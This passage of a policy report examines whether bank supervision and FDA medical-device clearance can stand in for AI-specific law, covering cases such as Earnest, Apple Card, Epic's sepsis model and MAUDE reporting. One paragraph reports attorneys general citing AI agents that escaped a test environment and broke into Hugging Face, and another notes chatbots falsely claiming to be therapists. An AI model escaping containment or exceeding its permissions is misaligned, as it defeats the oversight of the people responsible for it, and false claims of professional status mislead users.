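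These problems came to light under state consumer protection law and federal fair-lending law. Earnest is a non-bank lender and was not the main audience for the bank guidance, yet the settlement requires it to adopt a "Model Risk Management policy". It must keep an inventory of its lending models, record each model's data and parameters, and test the models for fair lending every year and again after an update or a credible employee complaint. The inventory and documentation are standard model risk management, but the attorney general had to add the fair-lending tests because the standard version does not reliably include them.

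The settlement also came nearly eight years after Earnest stopped using the college default rate. Applicants the variable harmed in 2016 would have had no public finding to rely on until 2025.

### Apple Card: no unlawful discrimination found

Investigators do not always confirm a suspicion. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his own wife's. Goldman Sachs, which decided on the applications, raised both women's limits within days, and New York's financial regulator opened an inquiry.

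The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact. The department used regression to analyse data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. Couples who shared their finances typically had different credit scores, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

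The department did criticise how Goldman Sachs had treated customers. A customer service agent could not explain the difference in the entrepreneur's case, and cardholders had to wait six months to appeal against their credit limit. The bank dropped the waiting period after the complaints became public. But the law had not required the bank to explain the low limits, because lenders had to give reasons only when they refused credit.

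This is the failure called unexplained decisions, although the bank could reconstruct its reasons when a regulator asked. A validator might well have judged the model explainable even though the customers had no explanation. A law that accepts banking supervision in place of its own duty to inform consumers would still leave such customers without an explanation, however good the bank's internal records were.

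The New York and CFPB results are compatible because the two agencies described different tests. New York compared people with equivalent credit characteristics. The CFPB's examiners asked whether a different model could produce smaller gaps between groups while predicting equally well. A model can pass the first test and fail the second if it relies heavily on a characteristic that one group is less likely to have, such as a mortgage in the applicant's own name. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that its findings did not prove that access to credit was equal, and called for stronger laws on credit scoring and discrimination.

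### What the GAO learned about bank supervision

In May 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of financial regulators. It reports that most of them believed their existing powers were generally enough to supervise AI. They reviewed AI mostly within ordinary examinations, if they had determined during planning that it mattered at a particular firm.

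The most useful evidence on model risk management comes from the OCC's review of seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many of the banks managed their AI models satisfactorily, and the OCC issued no *matters requiring attention*, which are written criticisms that require a bank to correct a deficiency. But some banks had rated their AI models as low risk, which could mean less frequent checks and lighter governance. Some banks' risk assessments did not explicitly consider how AI was different. Mistakes in risk rating matter more than a single badly validated model because they weaken every later check.

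All seven banks gave the OCC only limited information on how they tested AI for bias. The lack of formal criticism is therefore weak evidence that the models were fair. The OCC told GAO that it planned to keep assessing how banks handled bias.

The GAO also compared the three bank regulators' guidance with the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, and found the two generally aligned. One analyst scored each regulator's guidance against the framework's practices, and a second reviewed the scores. This is a more systematic comparison than most legislatures have made, but it covered only the texts. The regulators have since replaced the main text with 2026 guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, so the GAO's finding no longer shows that the guidance covers the AI banks are now buying.

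### The credit union regulator's two gaps

The GAO was much more critical of the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, or member-owned lenders. The NCUA's guidance on model risk, last updated in 2016, addresses only models of interest rate risk, but credit unions now also use models for lending decisions and fraud detection. The GAO found the guidance too narrow to compare meaningfully with the federal AI framework. NCUA examiners may consult the bank regulators' guidance but do not have to follow it.

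The NCUA also has no power to examine the companies that provide technology to credit unions, although bank regulators can do so for many services provided to banks. This is a serious limit because credit unions typically cannot afford to build AI themselves. An examiner can ask a credit union how it oversees its supplier but cannot inspect the model at the supplier. In 2015, the GAO asked Congress to consider granting the NCUA this power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025.

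The NCUA generally agreed with the recommendation to update its guidance, though its chairman warned that supervising suppliers might reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions. Two months later, according to CU Times (2025), its staff told the board that guidance tailored to specific uses of AI would be more effective and that any new requirements would go through formal rulemaking. Tailored guidance could work well, but each new use would have none until the agency wrote it. The NCUA website directs credit unions to other bodies' documents, such as a Treasury report on AI in financial services.

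One credit union that lacked good controls used an AI-driven program to approve loans instantly, skipping traditional steps such as verifying income. The NCUA sent it a letter criticising its governance, reporting and efforts to reduce the risk. Ordinary supervision caught this problem, which involved the kind of risk supervisors know best, that borrowers might not repay their loans.

Colorado's repealed bank clause also covered credit unions. If the act had taken effect, a credit union relying on the clause would have had a far weaker case than a bank, because the credit union regulator's guidance did not mention credit models.

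### Why the public list is so short

Federal rules make examination reports, supervisory ratings and matters requiring attention confidential. This information belongs to the agency, and a bank generally may not publish it without permission, even to defend itself. The main reasons regulators give are that banks are more candid with examiners if their answers stay private, and that news of a weakness could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Formal enforcement orders are mostly public, but supervisors settle most problems without one.

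The GAO's count of AI-related actions shows how much this hides.

| Agency | AI-related actions | Can the public read them? |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | 17 matters requiring attention since fiscal year 2020 | No |
| NCUA | One formal plan for a credit union to correct problems since fiscal year 2020, and the letter on instant loans | No |
| CFPB | Six enforcement actions since 2020, one over a large bank's fraud-detection system that unlawfully froze accounts | Yes |
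| Securities and Exchange Commission | At least eight enforcement actions in 2023 and 2024, some over false claims about using AI | Yes |

The 17 criticisms mean little without the number of times the OCC's examiners looked closely at AI. If they wrote no more than one criticism per examination, they would have found a deficiency in half of 34 examinations but in only 1% of 1,700.

Confidentiality also distorts any comparison between model risk management and consumer law. When a validator stops a faulty credit model before its first use, the bank has no reason to announce it, and an examiner who finds the fault usually can't. An attorney general who settles with a lender issues a press release. Consumer law cases would therefore dominate the public record even if model risk management caught far more problems. The public cases show that particular failures got past whatever controls a lender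 had, but they can't show how often that happens or that model risk management seldom works.

A legislature considering whether to accept bank supervision in place of an AI law usually cannot see the evidence that would best support its decision, because that evidence is in files closed to both the legislature and the public. Regulators could publish aggregate findings without naming any bank, such as how many AI models they reviewed, what kinds of weaknesses they found and how many the banks corrected. The CFPB's report shows that they can also describe individual findings anonymously, though it would be more useful if it gave the number of lenders examined.

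### Britain and the euro area

In Britain, the debate has been more about policy than particular firms. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which it thought could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee called for AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Financial Conduct Authority to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI. The authority defends relying on existing rules by saying that they already require firms to deliver good outcomes for customers and make named senior managers accountable, whatever technology a firm uses. It also argues that rules written for AI could soon be out of date.

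The authority is right that a broad duty can cover a system nobody had foreseen. But a duty to achieve good outcomes is only as useful as the firm's ability to measure them, and a firm may not know what counts as a good outcome for a chatbot that answers questions about pensions. The committee's request for guidance addresses this problem without a new law. The committee's criticism is weaker as evidence of failures, because members of parliament can question witnesses but cannot test a bank's models.

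The European Central Bank observed that few firms had effectively applied data management standards and adapted them to AI. This comes closer to an examination finding because it concerns what banks do. Like the OCC's review, it suggests that banks have general controls but have not adapted them to AI. The names of the banks and the details of individual examinations stay confidential in the euro area too.

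### AI agents: questions so far

In 2026 supervisors turned to generative and agentic AI. By June, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. They asked whether a system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank could shut it down, and whether suppliers' subcontractors met the bank's security standards. The questions were reportedly meant only to help the regulators understand how banks use AI.

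By October the questions had become more pointed. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three leading American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from disruption.

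These questions cover agents that exceed their permissions and banks that depend on shared suppliers, both of which the older validation cycle handles badly. But supervisors have not published an examination result showing, for instance, that a bank's agent made unauthorised payments or that a bank stopped one from doing so. Anyone who accepts bank supervision as adequate for agents today is relying on examiners who are still learning how banks use them.

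Twenty-six state attorneys general, including those of Colorado, Massachusetts and New York, asked Congress on 24 September to regulate the AI industry immediately. They see a potential threat to the financial system, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their main example was OpenAI's agents, which escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also cited incidents involving agents from Anthropic and Meta.

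These incidents show that a bank could face an agent that it neither bought nor approved, and that no inventory of its own models would include. None of them began with a bank's own system, so they are not evidence that bank supervision failed. The attorneys general want Congress to leave state laws in force. They also want federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, with public findings. Publishing findings would be a sharp change from practice in banking, where a bank's rivals may never learn what went wrong with a system they also use.

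### Limits on what examiners may criticise

While examiners were asking more about AI, their agencies were making it harder for them to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked the regulators to withdraw recent policies that require examiners to have stronger grounds for criticising a bank or escalating a criticism. She argued that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. The OCC and the FDIC had said in October 2025, when they proposed tighter limits on such criticism, that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks rather than on procedures and paperwork.

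The agencies have a point, because a bank with immaculate records can still have bad loans, and examiners who spend their time on the records may miss them. With AI, though, a procedural weakness is often the only warning before a loss. The banks that rated their AI models as low risk had not necessarily lost money as a result. If an examiner has to show likely financial harm before objecting, a mistaken rating may go uncorrected until the model fails. A model that wrongly refuses good applicants may never cause the bank a loss large enough to justify an objection.

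The change will also make the figures harder to interpret. If the OCC issues fewer AI-related criticisms in the next five years than in the last five, that could be because banks have improved their controls or because examiners need more evidence before they object.

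## How medical device clearance handles AI

Device regulators do most of their checking before sale, whereas bank examiners mostly look at models already in use. A legislature that accepts device clearance in place of AI rules is therefore relying on one decision about one product, based on the evidence its maker had at the time. In the United States, the public can usually read a summary of that decision, but bank examiners' findings seldom become public.

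### Three routes to market

Most low-risk devices, such as bandages, can be sold in the United States without prior review of the product. Riskier devices have three main routes to market. *Premarket approval*, the most demanding, is for high-risk devices such as heart valves. The maker must show with its own evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is mainly for moderate-risk devices. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. *De Novo* classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no suitable predicate. The FDA judges such a device on its own merits, and if it grants the request, later devices can use that device as their predicate.

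About 99% of the more than 155,000 devices that the FDA has cleared or approved since 1976 took the 510(k) route, according to *Beyond the 510(k)*. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 devices cleared this way among the 1,247 AI devices on the agency's July 2025 list. Speed is probably one reason companies choose this route. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the median 510(k) review of an AI device in 2024 took 151 days, compared with 372 for a De Novo request.

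The list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most work on medical images.

### A scan reader goes through a 510(k)

Suppose a company builds a neural network that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. When the network detects a possible bleed, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue.

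The company first states the software's *intended use*: to flag suspected bleeding in adults so that a radiologist reads those scans sooner. Much of the review depends on this statement. If the company claimed that the software could rule out a bleed, a missed bleed would be far more dangerous, and the FDA would expect stronger evidence and perhaps a different predicate.

Next the company picks a predicate, in this case a rival's triage program that the FDA cleared three years ago. The two products must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the new product is as safe and effective as the old one. A new type of neural network normally wouldn't raise different questions, because the FDA would still ask how many bleeds the product misses and how many false alarms it raises.

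For its performance data, the company tests the software on 300 stored scans not used in training. A panel of radiologists has agreed that 150 of them show bleeding. The software flags 138 of these, a sensitivity of 92%, and does not flag 135 of the other 150, a specificity of 90%. With a sample of this size, the true sensitivity probably lies between about 87% and 95%. If the predicate's figures were similar, the company has a good case. It does not have to show that patients get treatment sooner or that more of them survive.

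The test is legitimate, but hospitals should read these figures with care because half of the test scans showed bleeding. In an emergency department, the share might be 2%. Among 10,000 scans there, the software would flag 184 of the 200 bleeds and raise 980 false alarms, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

The *labelling* must state what the software is for, how it performed and what its limits are. Here it should warn users that the software is not for children and that a radiologist must still read every scan the software does not flag. The company also needs a quality system that covers design, testing, complaints and corrections. The FDA does not normally inspect that system before clearing a 510(k), so the reviewer relies mainly on the company's documents. After clearance, the main safeguards are inspections, injury reports and recalls.

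### What substantial equivalence leaves unproved

According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, clearing a device as equivalent shows only that it adds no new hazards and works at least as well as the older device it is compared with (its predicate). If an older scan reader often missed bleeds in patients with previous brain surgery, a new one could miss them too and still be equivalent.

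Colorado's 2024 act used "substantially equivalent" to compare a federal standard with the act itself. A 510(k) uses the term to compare two devices, so it provides no evidence that device law does what an AI law would have done.

Predicates can also form chains, since each new device may point to one that was itself cleared by pointing to another. The resulting drift is usually called *predicate creep*, and *Left to Their Own Devices* describes an example. In 2008 the FDA cleared a test that identifies where a cancer began by comparing the tumour's gene activity with that of 15 common tumours. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 kit for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database. The chain shows how little a device can have in common with its earlier predicates.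 It does not show that the cancer test was bad, because the FDA could still ask for data on the test itself.

Drift can also be gradual. Suppose reviewers accept a scan reader as equivalent if its sensitivity is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 92% to 82% without any product failing the comparison. Reviewers can prevent this by holding every generation to the same minimum.

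Almarie and colleagues found that the predicates of the AI devices cleared in 2024 had been on the market for a median of only 2.2 years. More than a third of the predicates were not AI devices. Using a non-AI predicate may be reasonable if both products measure the same thing, such as the volume of a heart chamber. But a non-AI predicate provides no benchmark for failures peculiar to trained models, such as a loss of accuracy on images from an unfamiliar scanner.

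### How much testing the public can see

A prospective study, which follows new patients as they arrive, is a harder test than one on stored images because it includes blurred scans, interruptions and users who misread the output, but few makers report one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, but only 41 of these studies were prospective and 12 were randomised trials. For 218 devices, the documents stated that nobody had conducted a clinical performance study. Results by sex were available for 145 devices and by age group for 117.

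Almarie and colleagues looked at 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, an incomplete sample, since the FDA's later list shows 253 for that year. The summaries for 73 devices gave the sex of the test patients, and those for 26 (about 15%) gave their race or ethnicity. That is much higher than the 3.6% that an earlier review found for race or ethnicity in devices up to 2023. Describing the test patients is easier than showing how the device performed for each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a 2026 review of radiology products, found that only 77 of 545 validation studies gave both the number of patients in a subgroup and the results for it.

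These figures measure what makers publish, and the FDA sees more. The FDA says in its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* that public summaries leave out most of what a maker submits, so reviewers may have had subgroup results that hospitals never saw. But those results may have been too imprecise to be of much use. If 12 of the 150 bleeds in our company's test were in patients under 40 and the software found 10, its sensitivity for that group would be 83%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%. A more precise estimate would require many more scans from younger patients, and a maker has little reason to collect them when the comparison is based on the overall result.

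### What European assessors check

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, the maker must show that the device meets a list of safety and performance requirements and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The maker does not need a predicate. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually in Class IIa or above, so the maker must involve a notified body.

| | US 510(k) | EU Medical Device Regulation |
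|---|---|---|
| Standard | As safe and effective as the predicate | General safety and performance requirements |
| Clinical evidence | As needed to show equivalence | A clinical evaluation of every device, which may use data on an equivalent device under strict conditions |
| Quality system | Required, but usually no inspection before clearance | Notified body audits it before certification and at least yearly afterwards |
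| Expiry | None | Certificate lasts at most five years |
| Public summary | For most cleared devices | Only for implants and Class III devices |

European auditors visit the company repeatedly, so they learn more about it than American reviewers do, but they don't always learn more about the product. For Class IIa devices, the notified body examines the technical files for only a sample of the maker's products, so it is possible that nobody outside the company has read the file on a particular scan reader. The American reviewer reads a file on every product that goes through a 510(k).

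Neither procedure sets a minimum number of women, older patients or members of ethnic minorities in the test data. Assessors in both systems can ask whether the data represent the intended patients, and good assessors will. The EU AI Act would make this an explicit duty, which is why the dispute over whether it should apply directly to devices matters. The public also has less information in Europe. Makers of most software there don't have to publish a summary, so outsiders could not repeat the American counts of prospective studies.

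### Changing the software after clearance

A device maker must send the FDA a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides for itself whether a change meets this standard and records its reasons. The rule works well enough for a device that changes every few years, but a company that retrains a model every quarter must either submit often or keep a growing file of changes it has judged minor. Many companies avoid the choice by locking the model, which prevents harmful updates but leaves known errors in place longer.

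Congress created another option in 2022. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without a new submission for each. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). As Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, explains, a plan should cover three things, which for our scan reader might look like this:

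- The planned modifications: retraining on scans from two further makes of scanner.
- The method for developing, validating and releasing them: where the new scans come from, how the company keeps training and test data apart, the minimum results a new version must reach, and how users will learn of the update.
- An assessment of their impact: the benefit of covering more scanners, the risk that accuracy falls on the old ones, and how the company will control that risk.

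Suppose the plan requires the retrained version to find at least 90% of bleeds on both the new scanners and the old ones. If it finds 93% on the new scanners and 92% on the old ones, the company may release it. If it finds only 88% on the old ones, the company may not release it under the plan, however well it does on the new ones.

If the company wanted hospitals to let unflagged scans go without a radiologist's reading, it would need a new submission. Even if the code were identical, the software would be ruling out bleeds instead of reordering a queue, which is a new intended use. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which changes fall outside a plan.

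Such a plan handles change after approval better than anything in the bank guidance, under which twelve monthly retrainings can each count as immaterial. The regulator agrees the limits in advance, and a missed limit is easy to recognise. Under a careful plan, the manufacturer also compares each version with the one the FDA reviewed, as well as with its immediate predecessor, so that small losses cannot add up. Congress took a similar precaution against predicate creep. Competitors that use the device as a predicate must compare theirs with the version the FDA originally authorised. Under a related rule in the EU AI Act, changes that a provider specified at the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

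Uptake of change plans has been slow. Almarie and colleagues found one in 28 of the 168 devices they studied. A plan covers only changes that the maker decides to make. If accuracy falls because a hospital's patients grow older or its scanner settings change, the maker does not have to file a new submission.

### Software outside the device definition

All of this applies only to devices, and in 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. Broadly, software that advises a health professional is not a device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, uses ordinary medical information, offers recommendations, and lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Our scan reader does not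 meet these conditions because it analyses images. Software that reads a patient's notes and lists three treatments with the supporting guidelines would probably meet them.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the January 2026 version drops that passage. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now intends to exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it will not apply its device requirements. The agency has not defined "clinically appropriate", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) observes, so in practice the developer will have to decide what qualifies.

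There is a sensible case for the change, since adding two poor options to a good one just to keep a program outside device law helps nobody. But a single answer is easier to accept without thinking than a list, and over-reliance is hard to detect from outside. The FDA made the change without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size.

Whether software counts as a device also depends on how soon the event it predicts would occur. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* discusses examples in which software that estimates a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk is not a device, but software that predicts an imminent event is. A doctor may have only minutes to question an alarm, much less time than for a ten-year forecast.

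Software that the FDA leaves alone under enforcement discretion is still legally a device. Colorado's 2026 act exempts devices "subject to oversight" by the FDA, so the maker of a single-answer program could argue that the act does not apply to it, even though the FDA isn't applying its own requirements. The exemption doesn't cover software that falls outside the device definition, so state duties apply unless another exemption covers the user.

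Wellness products also fall outside medical device oversight. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA's revised policy takes a lighter approach to wellness products that measure things such as blood glucose or blood pressure, if the maker avoids claims about diagnosing or treating disease. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on the same day.

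The position of hospitals that build their own tools is less certain. American rules excuse licensed practitioners from registration and 510(k) clearance for devices they make solely for use in their own practice. It is debatable whether this covers a hospital group running its own model across twenty sites, but the FDA has rarely challenged such use. EU law is clearer. A hospital may make and use its own device without review by a notified body if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It must still satisfy the general safety requirements, keep documentation and not pass the device to another organisation.

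### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so hospitals want early warning of it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model that gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not cleared it.

The first large outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), appeared three years later. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.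 At the study's alert setting, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. The model also caught only 183 patients whose doctors had not already given timely antibiotics, the group that stood to gain most from an alert.

Epic had reported a much higher AUC, between 0.76 and 0.83. The university's account, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes that the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Later work supports the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65, although results varied greatly between hospitals.

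Epic released a new version in 2022, with a different type of algorithm that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using scores produced in live use, and ran the old version silently on the same patients.

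| | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right, at a setting that caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is an improvement, and the researchers found no sign that it was disproportionately worse for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity. Its remaining weaknesses are mostly practical. Catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Epic also advises ignoring scores in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the rest, it gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases there.

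Models of this kind also look more accurate when they are evaluated per patient rather than per prediction. A per-patient evaluation credits the model if any one of perhaps a hundred scores crosses the alert threshold before sepsis begins, but a nurse has to react to each alert as it comes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, reports an AUC for version 2 of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their study was not designed to show whether the model saves lives.

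Epic's sepsis model arguably should have been regulated as a device all along. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave software that alerts staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device, and as of 2026 software that warns of an imminent event still counts as one. The agency has not publicly required Epic to seek clearance, though a competing product, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, went through De Novo review in 2024. When one company follows the rules and another doesn't, hospitals have little idea which tools anyone has checked.

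Clearance would have made Epic define sepsis, state who should act on the score, and submit performance data to a reviewer who could object to the use of billing codes. It might not have revealed how much accuracy varied between hospitals, because a typical submission draws on a few sites. A single clearance also doesn't fit easily with a model that each hospital tunes for itself, though a change control plan can cover local versions as well as updates for everyone. The more serious consequence of going without clearance may be that no one had the job of following up the bad results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

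### Generative AI and general chatbots

By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The agency has given "breakthrough" status, which offers closer contact with reviewers but is not permission to sell, to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that would interpret chest X-rays and draft the reports. Software that drafts a similar report from a radiologist's written findings instead of the image can avoid review, since Covington lists such report summaries among the tools that the January guidance favours.

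On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices. According to the paper, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing on representative samples. The bank had the same problem with its customer-service agent. The FDA is considering assessing devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by confirmation in realistic conditions. One option is to run the device silently alongside clinicians and compare its answers with theirs.

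The amount of evidence would depend on what the device does and how much harm a wrong output could cause, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The device's role can range from giving information, through directing or taking action under supervision, to acting alone. The OCC's tiers for bank systems use much the same considerations. Lenz mainly criticizes the paper for not explaining how a maker should decide which answers are acceptable when outputs vary, a question that ought to come before the choice of test.

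To address secrecy about models that device makers buy from other companies, the paper also suggests that the developer of a large language model could give the FDA a confidential file on it. Reviewers could consult the file when they assess any device built on that model. Banks have no comparable arrangement with their suppliers. The scheme would be voluntary, however, so it would depend on cooperation from developers who may earn little from medical customers.

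The most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. It is already allowing something close to one in its *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot*, where makers can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they collect data from real patients. For these products, monitoring has to provide the assurance that clearance normally would. One participant, according to MedTech Dive, is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

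None of this is policy yet. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that accompanies the paper, the FDA stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the necessary powers. Comments closed on 19 October. Two weeks later, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds and still planned to develop a policy.

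Device law depends on a product's intended use, which the FDA infers mainly from what the company claims. A chatbot sold as an all-purpose assistant is therefore normally not a device, even if many people ask it whether their chest pain is serious. A company that sold the same model to patients as a chest-pain adviser would need the FDA's permission. The exclusion for decision support would not apply, because it covers only advice to professionals. MedTech Dive cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health, and some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Such a claim might bring a chatbot under the FDA's authority. No device regulator oversees a chatbot that makes no medical claims, even if it gives bad advice, so an AI law that leaves medicine to the FDA would have to cover such chatbots separately.

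## What recalls and injury reports show about AI devices

Once a device is on sale, the FDA learns about its failures mainly from injury reports and recalls. Anyone can search both, so outsiders know far more about faulty devices than about faulty bank models. Manufacturers have recalled about one in twenty AI devices, and most AI devices have no injury or malfunction reports. These low numbers could mean that the devices are safe, or that the reporting system misses the ways AI fails. A legislature that relies on device oversight instead of an AI law needs to know which explanation is correct.

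### How a report reaches the FDA

The FDA publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The duties below come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
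| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer only | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer; to the FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. The duty to report applies if the device "may have caused or contributed to" the harm, even if the cause is uncertain. Doctors' offices have no duty to report, though anyone may do so voluntarily. Hospitals send most of their injury reports to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer usually decides how to describe an event to the FDA.

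According to Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA’s eMDR System*, the person filing the report chooses an event type (death, injury or malfunction), describes what happened and enters problem codes in sections F10 and H6 of the form. The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum and fall into 27 broad categories. One category covers computer software, including AI. Others cover wrong output, problems with use and cases with too little information to classify.

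Someone reporting a wrong answer from an AI device could reasonably code it as a software problem or an output problem. In FDA data for June to October 2026, which cover devices of all kinds, "Computer Software Problem" appears about 10,000 times and the term for incorrect or imprecise readings about 250,000 times. The forum's coding guide, IMDRF (2026), includes a worked example of AI software failing on a chest X-ray, which should help careful reporters. But MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, has no field that marks a device as AI, so researchers have to match reports with the FDA's list of AI devices themselves and can easily miss some.

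### One missed bleed

The scan reader from the previous section finds 92% of bleeds in head scans and moves those scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. If it fails to flag a small bleed, the scan could wait four hours while the bleed grows, and the patient could permanently lose strength in one arm.

Most likely nobody files a report. The software left the scan where it was in the queue and gave no error message. The radiologist spots the bleed as soon as the scan comes up and blames the delay on a busy night.

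But perhaps a nurse connects the missed bleed to the software, and the hospital writes to the manufacturer. The manufacturer reruns the scan and concludes that the software works as described, since a product that finds 92% of bleeds will miss 8%. It adds that, according to the label, radiologists should read every unflagged scan. It then files an injury report under the code "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem". Every statement in the report may be true, but a researcher who searches MAUDE for software problems will not find it, and anyone who does find it will read that the device worked as it should.

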